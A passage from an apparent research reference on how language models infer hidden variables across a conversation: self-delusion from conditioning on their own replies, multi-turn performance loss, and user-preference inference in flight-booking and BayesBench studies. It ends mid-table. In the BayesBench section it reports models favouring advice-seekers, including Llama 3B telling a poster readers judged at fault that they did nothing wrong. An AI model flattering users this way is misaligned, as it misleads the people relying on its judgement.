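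On the next turn, the model's technical reply is part of the context. In a training transcript, a technical reply has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in favour of "expert". If the model applies the same ratio to its own reply, its probability of "expert" rises from 0.50 to 0.82. But a random draw decided the style of that reply, and the user has revealed nothing.

The error then grows. When the probability of "expert" is 0.82, the model's next reply has a 77% chance of being technical. A second technical reply raises the probability of "expert" to 0.95, and a third raises it to 0.99. If the first reply had been plain, the probability would have dropped to 0.11 and probably kept falling. If users never reveal anything, the model eventually becomes almost certain in every conversation, and it is right in half.

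The consistency tests in the last section would not detect this. Before the model's first reply, its estimate has a 55% chance of moving to 0.82 and a 45% chance of moving to 0.11. The weighted average is 0.50, so the estimate has the martingale property. The model follows Bayes' rule exactly, but with the wrong assumption about how the reply was generated.

### Conditioning and intervening

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call such false inferences delusions. Their simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Records of these choices don't include what the expert knew, but a model trained on them correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, because the expert opened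 each one half the time. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true chance is one half.

The location of the prize, θ, is a latent confounder, a hidden variable that affects both the action *a* and the outcome *o*. An observer can infer θ from the expert's action, which depends on θ, but not from the model's action, which doesn't.

*Conditioning* on an action means treating it as an observation, which is evidence about whatever caused it. *Intervening*, written do(*a*), means treating the action as set from outside, so that it is evidence only about what it causes. The two updates are

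P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Intervening drops the factor P(a | θ), which describes how the expert chooses. In the example of the unknown user, this factor is 0.9 for experts and 0.2 for novices, and without it the probability of "expert" stays at 0.50.

The action stays in the last factor because what happens next depends on it. Suppose 60% of novices and 5% of experts say they are lost after a technical reply, and this user says they are lost.

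| Conversation so far | Probability of "expert", conditioning | Probability of "expert", intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative first message | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One technical reply | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| One technical reply, then the user is lost | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Two technical replies, then the user is lost | 0.63 | 0.08 |

The last row assumes that the user's message between the two replies gave no evidence about their expertise. After two technical replies and a complaint, a model that conditions on its own replies still assigns a probability above one half to the user being an expert.

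Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert being imitated played the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run, an imitator that conditioned on its own choices played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although machine 3 paid out only five times and machine 1 was the best.

The imitator kept playing machine 3 after losing because choosing the machine raised its confidence in it more than the loss lowered it. Choosing machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than machine 1, by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and a loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75, or one third. Each losing play therefore doubles the odds. With conditioning, the imitator got stuck on a poor machine in two of the three runs. With intervening, it tried several machines and settled on the best one in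 all three runs.

Counting the model's own replies as evidence makes little difference when the other party's messages already reveal the hidden variable. If a user's description of their work as a cardiologist puts the probability that they are an expert at 0.99, conditioning on the model's own technical reply raises it only to 0.998. The risk is greatest for variables that the other party's messages leave uncertain, such as an adviser's reliability before anyone has checked their claims.

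### Training a model to discount its own words

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is a training method they call counterfactual teaching. At each turn, the model writes its own reply, and the conversation continues from that reply. An expert who knows θ then shows what they would have written instead. The expert's reply never enters the transcript, but the model's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to that reply. For the other party's messages, the model gets the usual text-prediction penalty.

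Suppose the model in the earlier example has written a technical reply. Its choice had nothing to do with who the user was, so half of the users who receive such a reply are experts. The expert's own next reply would therefore be technical 55% of the time. The model learns to give a technical reply a probability of 0.55 at this point, instead of the 0.77 that ordinary transcripts would teach it, so it has learned not to treat its own reply as evidence about the user.

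The method needs an expert who knows the hidden variable and is available throughout training. Recorded conversations are not enough, because once the model's reply differs from the recorded one, the record no longer shows what would have happened next. Switching to another record that contains the model's reply could mean switching to a different kind of user. More recorded conversations would not help, and Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

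Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, propose retraining the model on its own actions and their outcomes, which requires no expert. In the box game, half of those outcomes would be a frog, so the model would stop expecting a prize. The researchers prove that repeated retraining removes the delusions in a class of simple decision problems, and they tested it on small models playing simple games. Including the outcomes is important. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's generated text to its training data would only confirm its delusions.

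Developers already train chat models on their own outputs, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may reduce the problem. Markers that show who is speaking could also help, because they let a network treat its own words differently from a user's. So although the theory predicts delusions in a model that only imitates transcripts, it doesn't settle how prone a modern chat model is to them.

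### Early guesses that persist

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) took tasks that models could do from a single message and had a simulated user reveal the details one at a time. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it gets the message about melting will probably answer three hours instead of the correct five.

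Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given in full at once. Putting the same pieces into one message lowered performance by only about 5%, so the rewording was not the main cause. In the coding and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when its first attempt came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the problems that invite early answers may also be harder.

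Repeating the information gives better evidence. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when all the pieces came in one message and 59.1 when they came one at a time. When they came one at a time and a final message restated them all, it scored 76.6. That final message contained all the facts, so something earlier in the conversation was still lowering the score.

Ortega's theory does not fully explain this. By the end, the user has supplied every detail, so the early guess adds no evidence. A perfect predictor would ignore the guess, much as it would barely change its view of the cardiologist. The models seem to reuse their earlier answers even when those answers should have no weight. Correct programs written over several turns were also 27% longer than those written from a single message, which suggests that models patched old attempts instead of starting again.

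Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with newer models. On a scale from 0 to 1, spreading out the instruction lowered scores by 0.137 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and about 0.19 on average across five models. They then replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose by 0.027, about a seventh of the loss. Padding the replacements to the length of the originals gave almost the same result, so the improvement did not come from shortening the context.

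The average change was small, but individual results changed greatly in both directions. On tasks scored as pass or fail, the edit turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. It helped greatly with calling software functions but made coding worse, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful work. Some of these changes are noise. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time, and when they reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

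Real conversations give the model less reason to rely on its own replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that a one-sentence summary of each past reply often worked as well as the full text, or better. Using conversations from public chat logs, they had an AI judge check 729 replies by GPT-5.2. It found that about 14% wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply, such as an invented fact or a setting from the wrong program. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all the cases they retested. This rules out length as the cause, but is otherwise unsurprising, because the replacement removed anything the model could have carried over. In one of these runs, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it.

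Training can remove most of the loss, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to information spread across a conversation as they would if it had all come in one message. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's replies can also be evidence about who is writing them. In the careful-or-guessing example, one wrong answer lowers the chance that the next answer is right from 0.70 to 0.57. That is a sensible prediction about an adviser. But if a model treats its own transcript as the work of an unknown author and imitates that author, a past mistake will make it more likely to write another. (The persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues used this effect, since they changed the model's character with replies under its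 own name.)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple addition task. The model had a list that gave a number for each word. On every turn it received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves and controlled how many were wrong. They scored only whether the model changed the previous total by the right amount, so mistakes already in the total did not count against it.

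The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They were almost perfect at that turn when the history was error-free, so the length of the conversation alone doesn't explain their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes.

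Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely text. They also suggest that the models may work through each turn afresh because the software removes their earlier reasoning. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. For models without this kind of reasoning, showing them only the most recent turns also reduced the problem.

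This seems to conflict with Laban and Hayashi, who found that the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the other models. A difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. In the running sum, the user's messages always contain everything needed to work out the right answer, so a model can ignore its earlier answers and recalculate. In Laban and Hayashi's tasks, a model that answers early has to fill gaps with guesses. The reasoning models' replies were also about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

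Reasoning doesn't always protect a model from wrong text either. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models an incorrect solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. On ten hard problems from a 2024 maths competition, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 52% to 18%. The accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed on those problems and fell by 4 to 6 percentage points on a similar set from 2025. Labelling the solution as wrong did not restore the smaller models' accuracy on most tasks. The incorrect solutions came from a few of the open models and appeared as drafts, not as the model's own turns. Models can therefore be misled by wrong text without treating it as their own, so a model that repeats its own error may just be copying text in its context.

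### Learning from one's own choices

The wording of a record can also affect what a model learns from it. For *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024), Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues had Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, play slot machines described in text. They fitted its choices with the constant-step method described earlier, in which each result moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards it, but used separate step sizes for results that were better and worse than expected. In the basic game, these were 0.87 for better results and 0.10 for worse ones. With those values, the estimate for a machine that pays out half the time would average about 90%. A model that learned this way about the advisers it chose to rely on would rate an adviser who guesses, and is right half the time, at about 90%. It would rate a careful adviser, who is right 90%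 of the time, at about 99%, so the gap between them would shrink from 40 percentage points to about 9.

In another version, some lines of the record said that "someone else" had played. Claude learned equally from good and bad results on those lines, but still learned more from good surprises than bad ones after its own choices (0.35 against 0.08). When the record also showed what the other machine would have paid, Claude learned more from bad news than good news about the machine it had not chosen.

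This resembles Ortega's imitator, which became surer of a machine after playing it and losing. However, Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in small transformers they had trained to win as much as possible, which outperformed both Claude and people. Those networks had no expert to imitate, so the delusion can't explain their behaviour. An agent that only has to pick the better machine can do well with inaccurate estimates, as long as it ranks the machines correctly. The fitted step sizes might also partly reflect a habit of repeating earlier choices. The experiment shows that the word "you" in a record can change how a model learns from it, but it doesn't show why.

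### When a model's own replies are informative

A model that ignored everything it had written would also make mistakes. The user's reactions often make sense only alongside the model's replies. "I'm lost" is stronger evidence of a novice after a plain explanation than after a technical one, and "the second one doesn't work" means nothing without the list it refers to. The model can also choose what to say in order to learn more, for instance by asking the warehouse adviser how they reached a prediction. (A benchmark called BayesBench compares active conversations of this kind with passive ones.)

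Replies can also preserve evidence that is no longer in the context. Suppose the model reads a month of delivery logs and writes that the adviser seems reliable, and the software then deletes the logs. If the model would write this about 80% of careful advisers and 30% of guessing ones, the remark has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Starting from even odds, the model should then assign a probability of 0.73 to the adviser being careful. If the logs are still there, counting the remark as well would count the same evidence twice. Ortega's rule of treating every past action as an intervention assumes that the model chose its words using only what remains in the context, which is not true once the logs are gone.

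Written calculations are instead useful because they save the model from repeating steps. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from its own arithmetic, because the answer already follows from the figures, but a real model may need many steps to reach it. A mistake in the working can make the result wrong, so the model should still be ready to check it against the original figures.

The hardest case is when someone else repeats the model's own claim, because the repetition looks like independent testimony. Suppose the model guesses in a shared chat that the adviser is careful, and the next day a colleague writes that the adviser is supposed to be very careful. If the colleague is just repeating what they read in the chat, they would have written the same thing even if the adviser were only guessing. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the model's estimate should not change.

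## Estimating a user's preferences and traits

When a user picks one flight out of three, the choice is new evidence about what they want, regardless of what the model said beforehand. Researchers have built experiments around such choices because they can calculate exactly what a Bayesian would infer from them. Like an adviser's reliability, a user's taste is a latent variable that the model has to infer from a record and then use in decisions.

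### The flight task

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a language model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then reveals which flight they prefer.

Every feature has a value between 0 and 1. The user has a hidden weight for each feature, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and a weight of 1 a strong preference for expensive ones. The user picks the flight with the highest score:

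score = Σ_k weight_k × value_k

Four features with five possible weights each give 625 combinations. Leaving out the user who is indifferent to everything makes 624 possible users.

The Bayesian reference comes from an ordinary program, the Bayesian assistant, which starts by treating all 624 users as equally probable. After each choice, it discards every user who would have picked a different flight. It then averages the remaining users' weights and recommends the flight that scores highest on those averages.

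A version with only two features, duration and price, is small enough to do by hand. It has 24 possible users. Suppose the first round offers these flights:

| Flight | Duration | Price | Possible users who would pick it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 12 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |

The user picks B, the long, cheap flight, which leaves 12 possible users. Their average weight is 0.54 for duration and −0.29 for price, so the program's best guess is that this person likes long flights even more than saving money. That is implausible, but a liking for either long flights or low prices would explain the choice, and the program's starting assumptions didn't include the fact that people usually dislike long flights.

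The next round offers a short flight (duration 0.2, price 0.3), a long one that costs slightly more (0.9, 0.4) and an expensive one of medium length (0.6, 0.8). The program recommends the long one, and the user picks the short one. Only three possible users would have made both choices, and their average weights are −0.17 for duration and −0.83 for price. The user now seems to care mostly about price.

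After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers. Random guessing would match the user's choice 33% of the time.

| Who recommends | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 58% |
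| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models show limited evidence of updating, which is a fair description of the small models. Llama 3.3 70B, however, gained 13 percentage points over the five rounds, more than the human participants did.

Several changes meant to help Gemma 2 9B made little difference to its recommendations, including 30 rounds instead of five, instructions to reason step by step, and plain numbers in place of descriptions. Giving it the Bayesian assistant's conclusions about the user in words didn't help much either, and left it at 38%. Poor inference can't be the whole problem, because Gemma also failed to apply preferences that the Bayesian assistant had inferred.

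Gemma's stated beliefs were better than its recommendations. Qiu and colleagues asked it to rate the user's preference for each feature on a scale from 1 to 5, and recorded the probability it gave to each rating. They then passed those probabilities to the Bayesian assistant's decision rule. The resulting recommendations were right 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the ones Gemma made itself, and the two sets agreed in fewer than half of the cases. This is a belief-action gap in an ordinary recommendation task. (The human participants had one too, with 42% agreement.)

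### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 6,240 five-round conversations. One version of the conversations contained the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, many of which were wrong in the early rounds. In the other, an "oracle" that knew the user's weights always recommended the right flight.

Imitating the Bayesian assistant worked better than imitating the oracle. After five rounds, the Bayes-trained Gemma was right 76% of the time and the oracle-trained one 61%. The gaps for the other two models were 13 and 15 points. The Bayes-trained models also responded to how informative a choice was, as they should. In the two-feature example, picking flight C would have narrowed the possible users to two instead of 12. The original Gemma did not respond to such differences.

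A plausible explanation for why a model learns more from wrong guesses than from right answers is that the oracle's answers depend on something that is not in the transcript. After the user has picked flight B, 12 different users are still possible, and the oracle would give them different recommendations for the same next set of flights. The training data therefore pairs the same evidence with different outputs. The Bayesian assistant always makes the same recommendation from the same record, so a model can learn the rule it follows. With unlimited data, a model should also learn the correct probabilities from the oracle's answers, for the same reason that it does from text prediction. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement from adding more examples.

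The training also helped with tasks the models had not practised. On hotel recommendations, the Bayes-trained Gemma was right 66% of the time, compared with 37% for the original. In a shopping task with real products, users wanted things like a machine-washable shirt in a certain size, and Gemma's accuracy rose from 54% to 73%. A program like the Bayesian assistant could not easily do the shopping task, because nobody has a practical way to write down every possible preference.

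Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. The original models did well with them from the start but never improved. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026), a summary of the work, van Steenkiste and Linzen say that untrained models often fall back on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Most people do want cheap flights, so a model can please them without learning anything about them individually. User satisfaction can therefore be a misleading measure of a model's updating.

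The trained models improved from round to round with these people, and the Bayes-trained ones did better than the Bayesian assistant. People don't always choose in line with the preferences they state, and a single inconsistent choice makes the Bayesian assistant permanently rule out the user's true weights.

### Four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker

To find out how the models arrived at their recommendations, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested Qiu's original, oracle-trained and Bayes-trained versions of Gemma against four increasingly demanding requirements. The model must act like a Bayesian, represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, use those beliefs, and compute its choice from them correctly.

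#### Acting like a Bayesian

The Bayes-trained model agreed with the Bayesian assistant's recommendation in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the oracle-trained model and close to chance for the original. These figures measure agreement with the assistant, which matches the user's true choice only 81% of the time. Reordering the earlier rounds did not significantly affect either trained model. Replacing three of the user's choices with random ones lowered agreement, as expected, because the noisier evidence makes the assistant's own estimates less certain.

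The models' mistakes also differed. When they disagreed with the assistant, the Bayes-trained model gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, while the oracle-trained model gave 48% and 26%. Both models were overconfident. They gave the flight they recommended an average probability of more than 70%, compared with 46% for the assistant.

#### Representing the beliefs

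Linear probes could recover the assistant's beliefs about the user's weights from both trained models. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured the error as a divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. The lowest error for the belief held before the last round was 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the oracle-trained one. A probe that always gave the five weights equal probability would have an error between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and probes on the original Gemma did hardly better. The beliefs became readable between layers 15 and 25 of the network's 42.

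However, in conversations where the decoded belief was closer to the assistant's, the model's probabilities for the three flights were no closer to the assistant's probabilities. This may be because some sets contain flights that suit the user almost equally well, and a model can choose wrongly among those even when its estimate of the user's preferences is accurate.

#### Using the beliefs

To test whether the models use these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues implanted a strong preference about one feature using the activation intervention described at the start of this reference. Their score averages how often the model switches to the right flight when the new preference requires a switch and how often it keeps its recommendation when no switch is needed. A model that never switches would score 0.5. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained model 0.52. A random vector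 of the same size had almost no effect.

When the intervention failed, the model had usually kept its old recommendation rather than switched to the wrong flight. The intervention's effect also depended on the layer. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation. This is direct evidence that a belief can be decodable at a layer where it has no effect on the model's output.

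There are two reasons for caution. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the intervention's layers and tokens based on what worked in the Bayes-trained model, so the oracle-trained model might do better with different settings. The effect was also weaker in Llama and close to chance in Qwen, even though the Bayes-trained Qwen recommended flights well too.

#### Computing the choice from the beliefs

Tsvilodub and colleagues next applied the Bayesian assistant's decision rule to each model's decoded beliefs, to see whether the rule made better use of them than the model had. For the Bayes-trained Gemma, this raised agreement with the assistant only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already making nearly full use of the beliefs the probe could decode. For the oracle-trained Gemma, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, which means the model held information about the user that it wasn't using. Llama showed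 the same contrast, but in Qwen the rule improved both versions by about the same amount, so the finding may not be general.

They also swapped beliefs between the two trained Gemmas. The oracle-trained model's score on the intervention test rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the Bayes-trained model's patterns replaced its own. The opposite swap lowered the Bayes-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore explain part of the difference between the models, and better use of those beliefs seems to explain the rest. Some of the drop could also come from the transfer, if the two models encode the same preference slightly differently.

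#### Turn by turn or all at once

A Bayesian reaches the same posterior by updating after every round or by processing all the evidence at the end, but the two methods need different information. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore blocked parts of the model's attention. One mask let each recommendation draw only on feedback from the previous round, which would be enough for a model that carries a running belief forward. The other let the final recommendation draw on the flights and feedback from every round, but cut the links between earlier rounds that a running belief would need.

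The Bayes-trained Gemma's agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 56% when it had to work turn by turn, and to 68% when it had to work all at once. Blocking the same number of tokens at random reduced it to between 28% and 38%. The model seems to rely more on rereading the whole record than on a belief carried over from the last turn, though it needs some of both. The other two models showed the same order with smaller gaps. If this holds for a model that tracks an adviser, deleting old messages from the context would make its estimate considerably worse, because the later messages would contain only part of that estimate.

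### Writing the belief down

A model could instead write its belief into the transcript and read it in later turns. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this by imitating a Bayesian program that also chooses which questions to ask. In their film task, the simulated user has hidden weights on eight attributes. The model asks the user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommends one of 40 films the user hasn't seen.

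One version of the model learned only the program's questions and recommendations. Another also learned to write out the program's estimate of the weights at each turn and, at the end, a score for every candidate film.

| Model | Recommends the user's best film |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% |
| Trained on questions and recommendations | 8.5% |
| Trained to write its beliefs as well | 34.5% |
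| The Bayesian program | 41.0% |

Li and colleagues looked into why the version without written beliefs did so badly. Giving it the program's questions hardly helped, but applying the correct calculation to the answers the model had collected with its own questions recovered much of the program's success. So the transcript contained most of the information, but the model couldn't turn it into a decision. The version that wrote its beliefs almost always recommended the film it had just scored highest.

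Another of Qiu's experiments shows that stating a belief and acting on it are separate skills. After Gemma was trained only on the users' preferences, without recommendations, the Bayesian assistant's rule chose the right flight 79% of the time using Gemma's stated beliefs, but Gemma's own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training on both raised that 55% to 78%.

Li and colleagues tested models on three tasks: a film task, a task about hidden logic circuits and a word-guessing game. Models trained on two of the three did no better on the third than the untrained model. This need not contradict Qiu's results, since flights, hotels and shirts all involve inferring someone's taste from their choices. Training on one kind of inference seems to help with similar problems, but there is little sign that it gives a model a general ability to update.

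### Recognising the user without predicting them

Most users talk to models that have had none of that training. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models without extra training, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models evidence one message at a time and used multiple-choice questions to measure their stated beliefs along the way. They repeated each question with the options in different positions, so that a preference for option A would cancel out.

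The simplest task used a coin with an unknown bias. Larger models distinguished more clearly between coins that landed heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. But they often gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1, while the smaller models gave probabilities too close to 0.5.

In the film-rating task, the model received a description of four types of user, with each type's average rating for every film. It then received 50 ratings from a new user, one by one, and had to predict the user's type and their rating for another film. Code names replaced the titles so that the model couldn't use prior knowledge of the films. Samanta and colleagues compared the model's answers with the Bayesian ones by total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 100 if they don't overlap.

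| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

Larger models were better at identifying the user, but their rating predictions were further from the Bayesian ones. Samanta and colleagues describe this as a gap between inferring hidden structure and using it.

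The numbers in the last column partly measure overconfidence, though. Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 40% for five stars, 40% for four and 20% for three, an average of 4.2. A model that gives four stars 100% has a distance of 60, although its average is off by only 0.2. A model that gives each of the five ratings 20% has a better score, a distance of 40, although its average is off by 1.2 and its prediction reflects no information about the user. The models were also given only average ratings, while the Bayesian reference used the full distributions, as Samanta and colleagues acknowledge.

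Their other measure, the error in the average predicted rating, supports a milder conclusion. This error generally fell or levelled off as ratings came in. Telling a model which type it had given the highest probability reduced the error in some cases but not others. The reminder should have made no difference if the model had already been making full use of its estimate.

### Taking the user's side

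In the other two BayesBench tasks, people describe their own situation and may do it badly. One uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people recount a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In the passive version, the model received the facts in order, with neutral acknowledgements in between. In the active version, a simulated poster told the story in conversation, and the model replied as an adviser.

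Models in the active version gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault. The bias was strongest early on, when the messages were mostly background. Larger models reduced it as more relevant facts emerged, while smaller ones tended to keep favoring the poster. The bias made final verdicts less accurate when the poster was at fault and more accurate when they weren't, so most models' overall accuracy barely changed and would not have revealed the bias on its own.

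The poster's style, whether neutral, defensive or self-blaming, made no significant difference to the final verdict, but it did change the advice. When posters blamed themselves, models argued against justified self-blame in 6% to 20% of replies, compared with at most 5% for the other styles. In one case where readers had judged the poster to be at fault, Llama 3B told the poster that they had done nothing wrong, and that reassurance became part of the context for the next judgement. Such replies could add to the bias in the way the previous section described, but the active version also changed the wording of the user's messages, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

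The medical task is closer to the warehouse problem, because the model has to decide how far to believe someone. A simulated patient reveals symptoms one at a time, and the model judges how urgent the case is on a four-level scale. Some patients report accurately, some exaggerate, some play their symptoms down, and some insist on their own diagnosis. Suppose an accurate patient reports unbearable pain in 80% of emergencies and 10% of routine cases, while an exaggerating patient reports it in 90% of emergencies and 70% of routine cases. The report has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of an emergency if the patient is accurate, and about 1.3 if they exaggerate. If the model considers both types equally probable, the ratio is 0.85/0.4, or about 2.1.

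By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80, while the smallest models gave it a probability much closer to 0.25, the level of a random guess. Yet the error in the models' urgency ratings stayed roughly flat as patients reported more symptoms. Stating the inferred style explicitly in the prompt helped several of the medium and large models. Not all of the error came from misjudging patients, because even when patients reported their symptoms accurately, the models rated between 54% and 95% of the cases in the second-highest category as emergencies.

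### Traits in ordinary conversation

Researchers get stated beliefs like these only by asking the model. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for estimates of the user inside the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which had no special training in estimating user traits. They trained linear probes on generated conversations where the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status were known, and could read all four from the model's activations. They then built a dashboard that showed these readings beside the chat and let people change them. Changing a reading altered the activations, and the model's replies changed too.

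So a model can pick up traits that nobody has mentioned and use them in its answers. But language models wrote the training conversations, so a probe for "little education" may detect the way a model imagines such people talk rather than an estimate of the user. Telling the two apart requires controls like those described later in this reference.

The dashboard and the flight task support opposite conclusions about untrained models, perhaps because their latent variables affect ordinary text to different degrees. A writer's education affects vocabulary, spelling and subject throughout a text, so tracking it helps a model predict text, but very little text depends on whether someone's preference for long flights is 0.5 or 1.

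Another way to test a model's picture of the user is to have it write the user's next message. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, did this with 11 open models of up to 397 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then wrote the user's reply, and an AI judge decided whether the reply was a genuine reaction to the answer. When they always picked the most probable token, the larger Qwen3.5 models almost never produced a genuine reaction after a school maths problem, although the largest solved 97% of the problems. They tended to repeat the original question instead. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, the 27-billion-parameter model's rate of genuine reactions rose from 0% to 22%.

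Cutting off the end of the model's answer made genuine reactions much more common on the maths problems, as one would expect if the test measures attention to the exchange. But the test doesn't measure beliefs about a particular person, because a model could write a sensible reply on behalf of users in general without knowing whether this one is a cardiologist or a student. A poor score also doesn't show that the model has no estimate of the user. In training a chat model, developers often score only the assistant's replies, as Qiu and colleagues did, so the model may get little practice at writing the user's part. Shekkizhar and colleagues present the rate as a measure of "interaction awareness", which they found to be largely unrelated to accuracy or size.

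### Untrained, larger and reasoning models

In the flight task, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no special training learned almost nothing about a user's preferences from five choices, and Gemma learned no more from 30. The Bayes-trained versions show that models of this size can learn such preferences, so the others failed because they lacked the training rather than the capacity.

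The negative result may not hold for larger models. Llama 3.3 70B improved over the five rounds without any extra training, and larger models also did better in BayesBench at identifying a type of user or patient. But Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned no model above 9 billion parameters, and Tsvilodub and colleagues examined only those fine-tuned models and their originals. We therefore don't know whether a large model without this fine-tuning would meet the last three requirements. There is good evidence that models released in 2024 tend to infer a trait and then use it poorly, but newer models would need to be tested separately.

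The evidence on reasoning models is thinner still. Asking Gemma 2 9B to think step by step did not help, but that says little about models trained to reason at length, and Qiu and colleagues leave the question open. As a calculation, the flight task is small. Checking 624 possible users against five choices takes 3,120 comparisons, which a short program can do at once. The harder part is knowing what to calculate, because the user says only that their preferences stay the same and never mentions weights or scores. (The protein problems in which Gemma 4 came close to the exact posterior spelled all of this out.)

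Tsvilodub's tests might also underestimate a reasoning model that did work out the user's preferences. The probes read the activations just after the user's feedback and just before the recommendation. If the model doesn't start its calculation until the next set of flights arrives, a probe just after the feedback could miss preferences that the model later infers correctly and acts on.

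## Estimating an opponent's strategy in repeated games

Researchers who study how models respond to real people seldom know what the model ought to conclude about those people. In a repeated game against a computer program, the researcher writes the opponent's strategy and so knows exactly what the model has to estimate. The researcher can also calculate how each move should change the model's estimate, and which reply would then earn the most on average, known as the best response. The researcher can therefore distinguish a wrong estimate from a poor choice based on a good estimate.

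In one prompt used by Sobotka and colleagues, the opponent is one of two types. The first type plays action A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Both types otherwise play B. Observing A gives a likelihood ratio of 0.63/0.28 = 2.25 in favour of the second type, and observing B gives 0.37/0.72 = 0.51. To add a decision, suppose playing A earns the model 6 points if the opponent also plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B. Playing B earns 3 and 5 points in those same cases.

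| Opponent's moves so far | Probability of second type | Probability that next move is A | Expected points from A | Expected points from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
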